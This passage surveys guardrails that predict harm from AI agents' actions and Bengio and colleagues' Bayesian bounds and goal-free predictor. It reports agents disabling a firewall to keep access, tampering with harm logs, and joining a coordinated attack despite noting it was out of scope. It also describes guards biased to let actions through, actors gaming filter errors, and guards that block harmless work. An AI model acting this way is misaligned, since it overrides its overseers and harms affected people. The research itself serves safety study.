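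Xiong and colleagues also tested how much the forecasts contributed. When the trained model had to judge without writing a forecast, the average over three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. When they gave it a summary of the real future, which no deployed guard could have, the average fell only to 5.2%. Better forecasts could therefore remove some of the remaining failures, but most seem to come from the model's judgment.

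VANGUARD's warnings mostly came late. When it had read only the first quarter of a run, an average of 28% of dangerous runs still ended in harm, and when it had read half, 17.5% did. A late warning is still useful if it comes before the harmful action, but these figures are weak evidence that a guard can recognise a bad run from its first few steps.

GPT-5.5 wrote the labels for VANGUARD's training data, and the runs in that data used simulated tools. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested each version of the model once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

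### Keeping a running risk score

Written forecasts take time and get longer as the task goes on. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts risk without them. An existing LLM converts each observation and action into a list of numbers. A small recurrent network, which updates its memory after each input, combines these lists into a compact risk state. For each proposed action, the network predicts the risk state that would follow and uses it to calculate two scores. One estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the other whether the run is heading towards a hazard.

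During training, the second score has to match a target that rises as the hazard comes closer. For an action d steps before the first hazardous one, the target is:

y = exp(−(d − 1) / 1.5), for d = 1, 2 or 3

This gives a target of 0.26 three steps before the hazard, 0.51 two steps before and 1 for the step just before. The hazardous action also has a target of 1. Earlier steps and all steps in safe runs have a target of 0.

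Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. In the version below, the agent also opens the sharing settings before creating the link. The scores for the build-up of risk are the training targets, and the scores for immediate hazard are invented for illustration.

| Proposed action | Immediate hazard | Build-up of risk | Running average | Recent average | Combined score |
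|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the internal file | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Move it to a workspace folder | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Open the folder's sharing settings | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Create a public link | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The running average starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new score for the build-up of risk. The recent average covers the last three of those scores. The combined score is high if any one of its three ingredients is high:

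S = 1 − (1 − immediate hazard)(1 − running average)(1 − recent average)

DreamGuard also gives each ingredient a fitted weight, which the example leaves out. The gate blocks an action if its immediate hazard passes one threshold, and holds it if the combined score passes another. Either decision interrupts the run, and DreamGuard does not suggest an alternative. With thresholds of 0.9 for blocking and 0.7 for holding, the gate stops the agent at the sharing settings, although that step has an immediate hazard of only 0.10. A guard that used only immediate hazard would not stop the agent until the public link. Lowering the holding threshold to 0.5 would stop the agent earlier, when it tries to move the file, which office workers routinely do for good reasons.

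The example assumes that something in the task, such as a request to send the file to a stranger, shows how the run will end. Without such a sign, the network would have to average over similar runs. If nine out of ten runs that began with these two steps ended safely, it would learn to score the second step at about 0.05 instead of 0.51. The target is also 0.51 even when harm is certain to follow two steps later, so the score can't be read directly as a probability of harm.

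Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe runs. For the holding threshold, they record the highest combined score in each safe run and pick a value that only a chosen share of these scores exceed. This limits the share of safe runs that have a false alarm, which matters because a long task gives the guard many chances to raise one.

The main benchmark, SafetyDrift, consists of runs in which risk builds over several steps. DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of the harmful runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. TRACES, another guardrail that tracks risk over time, flagged the same share of harmful runs but 33.3% of the safe ones. All these percentages are multiples of 1/27, so the test set appears to be very small, and DreamGuard's 3.7% may be a single false alarm.

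Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift. When they used it unchanged on three other benchmarks, the share of safe runs it flagged rose to 9.8%, 13.6% and, on AgentDojo, 29.4%.

On SafetyDrift, the network's early warnings came an average of 3.6 steps before the hazard. The training targets cover only the last three steps, so the network may partly have learned which of the benchmark's tasks tend to end badly.

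A comparison on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of data leaks, stolen credentials and similar risks, provides better evidence for prediction. When Lin and colleagues calculated the scores from the present state instead of the predicted next one, false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while the guard caught about the same share of harmful runs. Predicting the next state therefore helped the network recognise safe actions.

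DreamGuard also ran alongside an agent built on GPT-5.1 in 100 cases from the same benchmark. With DreamGuard, 35 of the 48 dangerous cases ended safely, compared with 32 with TS-Guard, the best rival, and 9 without a guard. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless cases with either guard. DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed, since a check takes about 25 milliseconds.

### Calculating the chance of reaching an unsafe state

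*ProbGuard* (2025), which first appeared under the name Pro2Guard, describes a guardrail that estimates an explicit probability. It reduces the agent's situation to one of a limited number of states and models the agent's behaviour as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. A method called probabilistic model checking then calculates the chance h(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s:

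h(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × h(s′)

P(s, s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. States in which the task has ended safely have h = 0. Suppose that in past runs, 10% of agents that moved an internal file to a workspace folder went on to open the sharing settings, and 40% of those then created a public link. All the others finished safely. The risk is 0.4 at the sharing settings and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 at the folder. A guard with a threshold of 0.2 would allow the file move and stop the agent at the sharing settings.

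The calculation adds up every possible rollout at once, so the guard does not have to choose a horizon. Its weakness is the list of states, which people have to design by hand, as Lin and colleagues point out. If a state does not record whether a folder belongs to a customer or a colleague, both cases receive the same probability. The experiments in *ProbGuard* involve self-driving cars and embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. States are easier to define in these settings than in office work. *ProbGuard* concludes that the method can make both the cars and the agents safer without making them worse at their tasks.

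### Removing dangerous tools in advance

All the guardrails above act only after the agent proposes an action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) intervenes one step earlier, when the agent requests a list of the tools it can use. Its guard runs on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and operate outside tools.

For each tool request, an LLM predicts the next state and gives it one of three labels:

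- In a safe state, no action can lead directly to a catastrophic failure.
- In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one action could cause such a failure.
- In an unsafe state, the failure has already happened, or every available action leads to it.

The third label also covers states in which the agent hasn't broken anything yet but can no longer avoid it. If the model predicts an unsafe state, the guard blocks the request and returns an error. Otherwise, the guard allows the request and removes any tools that would be dangerous in the new state from the agent's next tool list.

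Wang and colleagues describe an agent that obtains administrator tools and switches off the firewall to make sure it keeps its access. Without the firewall tool in its list, the agent opens only the network ports it needs. Removing the tool avoids having to refuse the agent's action and have it try again, and this works with any agent that gets its tools from the server. But a removed tool may have had harmless uses, so a wrong forecast can make a legitimate task impossible.

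In theory, SafeMCP's guard leaves only actions with zero chance of leading to an unsafe state. But an LLM decides which tools to remove, so the protection depends on how accurate the LLM's forecasts are. SafeMCP uses the three labels as its risk score and has no numerical threshold.

Wang and colleagues report that SafeMCP reduced risk and kept agents useful on ToolEmu, AgentHarm and a benchmark they built. They trained SafeMCP on tools from the first two, so the results on those two are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tools.

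### How the designs compare

| Design | What it predicts | Horizon | Cost per action | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Screen changes, long-term effect and broken rules | Next step, plus a direct forecast for the rest of the task | One LLM call, about 7.3 seconds or more in tests by Lin and colleagues | Returns the action with advice; agent revises its plan |
| SeerGuard | Next phone screen and a safety label | One step | About 1.65 seconds | Ends the task |
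| JANUS (VANGUARD) | The agent's likely next actions and a safety label | Rest of the run, in summary | Two texts from a model with 8 billion parameters | Stops the run |
| DreamGuard | Next risk state and two scores | One step, with scores trained on hazards up to three steps ahead | About 25 milliseconds | Holds or blocks the action |
| SafeMCP | Next state, a safety label and tools that would be dangerous there | Next step and the tool choice after it | One written forecast from an LLM | Removes tools or blocks the request |
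| ProbGuard | Chance of ever reaching an unsafe state | No fixed limit | A calculation over a list of states | Intervenes before the violation |

Almost all the evidence for these designs comes from the people who built them. They chose different agents, benchmarks and definitions of harm, so scores of 99% in one paper and 96% in another do not show which guard is better.

Lin and colleagues tested SafePred alongside their own system and got much worse results than Chen and colleagues had reported. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark for the delayed harm that SafePred is meant to catch, SafePred flagged 37% of harmful runs and 44% of safe ones. In the live test with GPT-5.1, the agent completed 67% of the harmless cases with SafePred and 94% without a guard. Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor, and counting flags leaves out the advice that SafePred returns to the agent. Even so, SafePred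 was not recognising delayed harm on SafetyDrift, since it flagged safe runs more often than harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues, who tested predictive guardrails independently, found that giving forecasts more influence over an agent does not steadily make the agent safer.

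## The case for a mathematical bound on the probability of harm

SafePred, VANGUARD and DreamGuard give verdicts with no bound on their error. ProbGuard calculates an explicit probability, but from a single model of the agent's behaviour, so the result is only as accurate as that model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a number that the true probability of harm is very unlikely to exceed, even though that probability is unknown. The gate would compare this number, instead of a best estimate, with the threshold.

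The usual alternative is to test an AI system before release. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues that such tests are only spot checks, which can reveal a danger but can't show that the system is safe. Conditions may differ after release, attackers may try something new, and the system may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. He therefore wants a case-by-case check as well.

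### Theories, priors and posteriors

In this work, a theory is a full account of how some part of the world behaves. It gives a probability for everything the predictor might observe and for the harm that might follow each action.

Suppose the office agent proposes to delete the folder "backup_old", and there are only two theories about the office. According to theory A, old folders are no longer needed, and deleting one causes harm one time in a thousand. According to theory B, the finance team keeps its only copies of records in old folders, and deleting one causes harm half the time. One of the theories is true, but the predictor hasn't identified which.

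The prior is the probability that the predictor gives a theory before it looks at the evidence. Let it be 0.5 for each. The evidence is that nobody has opened the folder for a year, which would happen 90% of the time if A were true and 10% of the time if B were true. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / Σ P(T′) × P(D | T′)

T is a theory, D is the data, P(T) is the prior, and P(D | T) is the probability of the data under that theory. The left-hand side is the posterior, the theory's probability after seeing the data. The sum runs over all theories T′, so that the posteriors add up to 1. Theory A's posterior is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for theory B.

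A real predictor would need far more than two theories, and someone would have to choose a prior for each. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues consider the theories that fit the data and favour the simple ones, meaning those with short descriptions.

### What an average can hide

The standard way to forecast with several theories is to average their predictions, weighted by their posteriors:

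0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

With a threshold of 10%, the gate lets the agent delete the folder because the average risk is 5%. But the risk is about 0.1% if theory A is true and about 50% if theory B is true.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions amounts to a vote, and the member who is right may be outvoted. Listening only to the member who predicts the most harm would be safe, since the true risk can't be higher than that. But in a large enough committee, somebody will predict disaster from any action, so the gate would block everything. The predictor therefore needs a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

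The first of the paper's two methods multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm it predicts and picks the theory with the largest product. The table adds a far-fetched theory C, under which deleting any folder today wipes the whole drive. C's posterior is so small that including it hardly changes the posteriors of the other two theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Product |
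|---|---|---|---|
| A: old folders are leftovers | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B: old folders hold the only records | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| C: any deletion wipes the drive | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The gate selects Theory B and uses its prediction of 0.5 as the estimate. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so the gate blocks the deletion that the average would have allowed. Theory C predicts something worse but is too implausible to be selected.

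The second way is to shortlist the plausible theories and take the highest prediction among them. The predictor ranks the theories by posterior and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Theory B's posterior is about 0.1, out of a combined 1.0. If α is 0.05, B makes the list and the estimate is 0.5. If α is 0.2, B drops out and the estimate falls to 0.001, well below the average, so the choice of α can affect the estimate more than the evidence does.

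If the posteriors are right, about 5% of deletions like this one will cause harm. An operator who wants to limit total damage over thousands of small cases therefore has good reason to use this average. The cautious estimate makes more sense when a single failure would be unacceptable, or when the operator doesn't trust the posteriors.

### The result for independent observations

The first theorem covers independent, identically distributed data. Every observation comes from the same source, and earlier observations have no influence on later ones, as with repeated rolls of one die. It makes these assumptions:

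- The true theory, T\*, is one of the theories under consideration, and its prior is above zero.
- The theories form a countable set, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
- No two theories make identical predictions about the observations.

Then, with probability 1, there is some number N such that after N or more observations the following holds for every proposed action:

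P(H = 1 | x, T\*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, T̃, D)

H = 1 means that the harm event occurs, x is the situation together with the proposed action, D is the data so far, and T̃ is the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Nobody can calculate the true risk on the left-hand side, but calculating the right-hand side requires only the posteriors and the theories' predictions.

The proof starts from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Under these assumptions, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate, so after some point it is higher than that of any rival. If a rival then has the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm, it must predict at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does, because its posterior is lower. If the true theory has the largest product, the bound equals the true probability of harm.

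The theorem's weak point is that it doesn't specify how large N is. Evidence for the true theory over a rival accumulates at an average rate that depends on how much their predictions of the observations differ. Separating two theories that disagree only about a rare disaster could therefore take an enormous amount of data, and these are the theories a guardrail most needs to tell apart.

The theorem also applies only once the true theory has the highest posterior probability. By then, a gate could get the risk exactly right by using the most probable theory. Caution would be most useful before that point, when a cautious choice is a sensible hedge but is not covered by the theorem.

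### The result for dependent observations

An agent's observations depend on what happened earlier, unlike rolls of a die. If it deletes a folder today, it will see a different drive tomorrow. In the second theorem, each theory therefore assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, in which each observation may depend on all the earlier ones. The set of theories must still be countable and contain the true theory with a prior above zero, but it may now include duplicates.

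The operator chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound ever fails, and sets α below δ × P(T\*). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step t and for every proposed action:

P(Hₜ = 1 | x, T\*, Dₜ) ≤ max P(Hₜ = 1 | x, T, Dₜ), over all T in Sₜ

Hₜ = 1 means harm at step t, Dₜ is the data up to that step, and Sₜ is the shortlist for the chosen α. The bound covers the whole run from the beginning, not just the steps after some unknown N.

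The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, 1 / P(T\* | Dₜ). Misleading observations will sometimes push it up, but Bengio and colleagues show that it never rises on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a share price that doesn't rise on average. If the price had more than a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold, buyers could expect to make money, which contradicts the assumption.

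It follows that the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is also above α, so the true theory is on the shortlist. The highest prediction on the shortlist is then at least as high as the true theory's.

In the folder example, both priors are 0.5. If the operator accepts a 10% chance of failure, α must be below 0.05, so theory B stays on the shortlist and the gate blocks the deletion. With a million equally likely theories and a 1% chance of failure, α would have to be below one in a hundred million. The shortlist could then contain theories with almost no support, and a single one that predicts harm would be enough to block an action.

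The paper also gives a much weaker version of the product rule for dependent data, which divides the largest product by δ × P(T\*). In the folder example, this gives a bound of 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

The bound applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up. If the gate releases 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 93%.

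The shortlist has an advantage when an agent could tamper with the records of harm. Suppose one theory defines harm as what really happens and another defines it as what the incident log records. While the log is accurate, observations can't distinguish the two theories, and both are likely to stay on the shortlist if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the gate can block the first attempt. It needs to do so because after a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

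### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules in a simulation small enough for exact calculation. An agent plays a slot machine with ten levers, each of which has some combination of ten possible features. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and individual payouts vary around that average. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and each one is a theory. The agent can see the features but has to work out the list from the payouts.

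The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit set at roughly the average payout of the best lever, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. This design is meant to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail blocks every lever. The comparison covered 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. One guardrail was given the true theory, which the others lacked, to show what perfect knowledge could achieve.

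| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Almost none at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all theories | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory at higher thresholds |
| Shortlist, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
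| Shortlist, medium α | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average |
| Shortlist, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower because episodes end early |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

The cautious rules did not clearly beat the plain average. At their most cautious settings, they prevented explosions mainly by stopping the game, and at medium settings they did about as well as averaging. However, the simulation favored averaging because it drew each hidden list at random from the same distribution that the guardrail used as its prior, which guarantees that an average over theories is calibrated. The case for caution is stronger when the prior may be wrong, which this simulation did not test.

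The theorem also guarantees little at the more useful settings. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee at the 90% level needs α below about 0.0001. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. Almost everything was blocked when α was close to zero, so there may be almost no values of α that give both a guarantee and a usable agent.

In a separate check with random pulls and no blocking, the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem requires. But with a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. It did well overall because of the safer levers, where a mistake matters less.

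### Whether the true theory is on the list

Both theorems hold only if the true theory is among the candidates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes the guarantee circular. To know that the candidates include a correct theory of everything relevant to harm, a developer would have to check that the system's model of the world is adequate, and the guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary. The forum automatically rejected the note under its ban on text written with LLMs, so it carries little authority, but its argument is easy to check against the theorems and is largely right about them.

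Contrary to the note's claim that nothing is left if the assumption fails, Bengio and colleagues offer a partial fallback for independent data. When the true theory is missing, the posterior can instead concentrate on the theories whose predictions are closest to those of the true theory. This does not restore the bound on harm, because a theory can be the best available at predicting ordinary events and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

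In an example from the paper's appendix, a coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two theories, in which the coin is biased equally strongly towards heads or towards tails. Its posterior swings between the two forever and at times comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each. Suppose the theories give heads a probability of 70% and 30%, and that heads causes harm. Whenever the predictor is nearly certain of the 30% theory, even its cautious estimate of the risk is 30%, although the true risk is 50%.

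A broader set of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also lowers each theory's prior. This requires a lower α, which makes the guardrail block more actions. A prior that favours simple theories eases this trade-off if the true theory is simple.

The set must also be countable, whereas many statistical models have continuous parameters. This seems a smaller problem. For some well-behaved families of models, theorems show that the posterior still concentrates around the true parameter values. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so a neural network has a finite number of possible settings, but that number is so large that each setting's prior is again tiny.

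### Whether anyone can calculate the bound

A computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly to 1,024 slot-machine theories, but not to theories about offices, people and software. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors expects most readers to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agrees. The co-author describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is more modest than a formal proof that a system is safe.

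The researchers' main answer is amortised inference, in which developers train a neural network once to give approximate posteriors quickly, instead of doing a long calculation for every question. Bengio points out that these estimates can approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data. More computing power would then improve the guardrail, although in most accounts of catastrophic risk it increases the danger.

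Besides approximating the posterior, the gate has to search for a cautious theory each time the actor proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, and they suggest training a network to propose likely candidates. Because a complete theory of the world may also be too large to handle, they hope to derive bounds from partial theories, much as a careful person imagines a few ways a plan could go wrong.

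Their list of open problems also includes how to define harm. A rule written in ordinary language has to be translated into an event that can be assigned a probability, and labeling by hand can't supply enough examples. They propose letting the predictor keep several interpretations of the rule, each with its own probability, so that an ambiguous rule makes the predictor uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

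Excessive caution is another open problem. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, the theory that deletions are safe until next Tuesday and disastrous afterwards fits everything observed so far. The theorems limit how far the guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how far it can overestimate it, and in practice overestimates cause false alarms. The researchers suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to give the predictor evidence against such theories.

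The last problem is that a trained predictor makes mistakes, and an actor might learn to find them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses a simple version of this problem. A system writes N answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest quality score. Some harmful answers pass the filter by mistake, and choosing the highest score can favour them.

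Suppose that 1% of the answers that pass the filter are harmful and that harmful answers always score highest. The chance of returning a harmful answer is 1% if one answer passes and 63% if a hundred pass. The filter's error rate is the same in both cases, but picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set is more likely to select one of its errors. An actor that can revise a blocked action many times has a similar opportunity to find a harmful version that passes.

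A system can reduce the effect by keeping its choice among the answers that pass close to random. If the choice is purely random, the risk stays at 1% however many answers there are. No selection rule of this kind can remove that 1%, which depends on the filter.

### Later attempts

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) relaxes some of these requirements. It avoids the search for a cautious theory by changing how an agent views its rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's theories allow for a terrible reward of −L that it has never received. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. When the reward it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another AI system.

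Suppose L is 99 and the future is either perfect, with a reward of 1 at every step, or terrible, with a reward of −99 at every step. The expected reward falls to −1 when the chance of the terrible future is 2%. The agent still averages over its theories, but even a theory it considers unlikely can trigger a handover because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time, although it asks for guidance less and less often. At step 1,000, it has a 10% chance of starting a period of guided exploration, and at step 1,000,000 a 1% chance. They also prove that any event simple enough for a short program to detect will happen first under a mentor's control, if it happens at all. If the mentors never wipe a drive, for example, the agent would not wipe one either. The mentor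 only needs to know a safe action, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one. The proofs still assume that the agent's theories include the true environment, and no computer could run this idealised agent exactly.

The task is easier when engineers know the general form of the true theory. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) covers physical systems described by how they store and exchange energy. The controller uses data to form a posterior over possible energy functions, and accepts only commands that satisfy a safety condition with posterior probability at least 1 − η, where η is a small number chosen in advance. By the theorem, a system that starts in the safe region stays there with the same probability. The choice of η works rather like α, since a controller can ignore a theory with a posterior of 0.1 if η is 0.2 but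 not if η is 0.05.

Fast approximation of posteriors has also improved. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a single network that takes a description of any of many different statistical models, together with the data, and returns an approximate posterior. On their benchmarks, its accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods that start afresh for each problem, and it needed much less computation. But a researcher can write these models down as a list of parts, and a theory of an office would be far more complex. The network also approximates each posterior with a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak, so it could miss a small, separate group of theories that predict disaster, which the cautious search is meant to find.

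Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a more practical method in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a predictor to approximate the posterior forecast directly, and the gate would use that forecast without searching for the most cautious theory. The gate would also apply a margin to allow for the predictor's errors. If the threshold is 1% and the predictor is very probably within 0.4 percentage points of the exact posterior, the gate releases only actions whose estimated probability of harm is below 0.6%.

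The margin's reliability depends on the estimate of the error, and the paper leaves measuring that error to future work. The accuracy claim also applies only to the questions that the predictor typically receives in use. The predictor can still be overconfident on rare questions, and an actor looking for loopholes would seek those out. The paper does not address deliberately hostile questions.

Using the posterior forecast also brings back the problem of the outvoted theory. The folder's average risk of 5.09% would stay below a 10% threshold even with a margin of four percentage points added, so the action would be allowed. The paper states that its guarantees are relative to the posterior, not the real world, and that its theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Its main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that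 underestimates harm in a coordinated way.

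## The case for a predictor with no goals of its own

A predictor could underestimate harm in a coordinated way if it had a goal that letting actions through would serve. Suppose the office agent proposes deleting "backup_old", and the model checking it has learned in training to help other AI systems finish their tasks. The model could estimate the risk at 0.5% when its evidence supports 30%, and the gate would allow the deletion. Anyone who saw only that estimate would take it for an ordinary mistake.

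The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, argue that a guard should be honest and have no stake in what happens. They expect current language models to fall short on both counts because of how developers train them. The models first learn to continue text by people who write to persuade, defend themselves or get things done, and the models may pick up those drives along with the facts. Developers then reward answers that human raters like, which teaches the models to influence raters. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues give sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a current example of the resulting misalignment.

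Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, mention that some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, a tendency that would be worse in a guard. They also cite the later investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its peers were doing it. These agents were actors, so the case doesn't show that a guard would side with them, but it makes it harder to assume that a second model of the same kind is an independent check.

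### Intelligence without aims

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts. Affordances are what a system can do, goal-directedness is whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and intelligence is how well it learns and reasons. A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a number. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. LawZero's planned system, the Scientist AI, would be highly intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances, since its predictor could only output probabilities.

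By this definition, even a classifier has a preference if its developers give one of its labels double weight. An operator who wants a cautious guardrail should therefore lower the blocking threshold without changing the predictor's estimates.

The predictor must also be able to understand what it is checking. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues require it to be "at least as cognitively capable" as the AI it checks, so that the AI can't easily get around it. The AI might, for instance, write a program with a flaw too subtle for a weaker predictor to find. Bengio and colleagues would also let the predictor reason for longer about questions that look designed to exploit its weaknesses.

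Results from existing guards suggest that this demand is too strict for ordinary agents. VANGUARD, a guard with 8 billion parameters, greatly reduced the harm done by an agent with 32 billion. But that agent was not trying to outwit its guard, and the demand makes the most sense for agents that are.

### Recording who said what

LawZero's Scientist AI would be trained on records of who wrote what and when. Suppose a note in the office files reads "backup_old is safe to delete". An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like this one. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a record that a named colleague wrote, on a certain date, that the folder was safe to delete. This record is true even if the colleague was wrong. Whether the folder is safe becomes a latent variable, something nobody has observed directly and the predictor has to estimate.

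Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation. Developers would state direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as plain facts, and attribute nearly everything else to a source. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on those pages would start reproducing the claim, while a model trained on attributed versions would mostly learn about the people who make it.

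The same step should also keep human goals out of the predictor. The predictor treats a threat or a plea in the data as evidence about the person who wrote it, and its task is to explain why they did. Likewise, it would treat an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page as part of the page's content, not as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against planted instructions, but they leave the question to future work.

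During training, a second component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for each record. When the record is that somebody claimed X, the proposals must include "X is true". For the note about the folder, other proposals might be that the colleague was guessing or wanted more disk space. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit the data as a whole. A single fact, such as the finance team keeping its only records in old folders, might explain an email, a complaint and an audit report. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to end up with higher probabilities than separate explanations for each piece of text.

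Training aims to make the predictor Q match the Bayesian posterior P. The training loss J(Q) is zero only when Q and P give the same answer to every question. The predictor can answer immediately, or it can average over several sets of explanations from the Explainer, which is slower but should be more accurate.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Explainer, the component that proposes explanations, doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates whatever it proposes. They compare the predictor to a mathematician checking a stranger's proof. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a biased Explainer could still mislead the predictor by leaving explanations out. If none of its explanations include the finance team, the predictor averages over explanations in which the folder is harmless.

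Bengio and colleagues also consider whether the predictor will learn what the factual form means. Outside science, nearly all training text consists of claims, so "the folder is safe" could come to mean only "people would call the folder safe". They reply that the Explainer must keep proposing the plain fact as a separate statement, which has to stay consistent with paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims elsewhere in the data. They present this as an assumption for engineers to test, for example by asking the same question in both forms.

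### Training that ignores what answers cause

Training has to avoid giving the predictor goals. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no part of the process may reward, penalise or select it based on the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and also some ordinary engineering. For example, a company could not run two versions of the predictor in its offices for a month and keep the one that led to fewer accidents. If a deletion went wrong, the company could still add a record of it to the next training set as one more observation to explain. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing those effects.

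The formal version of the rule relabels possible futures. A relabelling σ leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such relabelling:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the counter and still be perfectly accurate.

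Suppose the predictor had the goal of moving the counter to +5. It would announce 75% at both +3 and −3, because +5 lies to the right of both. But left and right are mirror images in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at +3 must announce 25% at −3. It therefore can't steer towards +5 from every position. It can still steer towards 0, because steering inwards from both sides preserves the symmetry.

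Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has. They do not analyse that number, so it is unclear how much the rule would prevent in an office, where the alternatives are rarely mirror images. They apply the requirement to the training process rather than to every predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor will break the symmetry simply by making lopsided mistakes.

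### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The counter is an extreme case of a common problem called performative prediction, in which announcing a forecast alters the result. Suppose savers stay calm if the announced chance of a bank failing is 10% or less, and the bank then fails 2% of the time. If the announced chance is higher, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 90% of the time. Announcing either 2% or 90% would be accurate, so a predictor that preferred one outcome could bring it about without making a false statement.

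A guardrail blocks actions when the predicted risk of harm is high, so the predicted harm doesn't happen. If developers scored those forecasts against actual events, the estimates would look too high, and further training would lower them.

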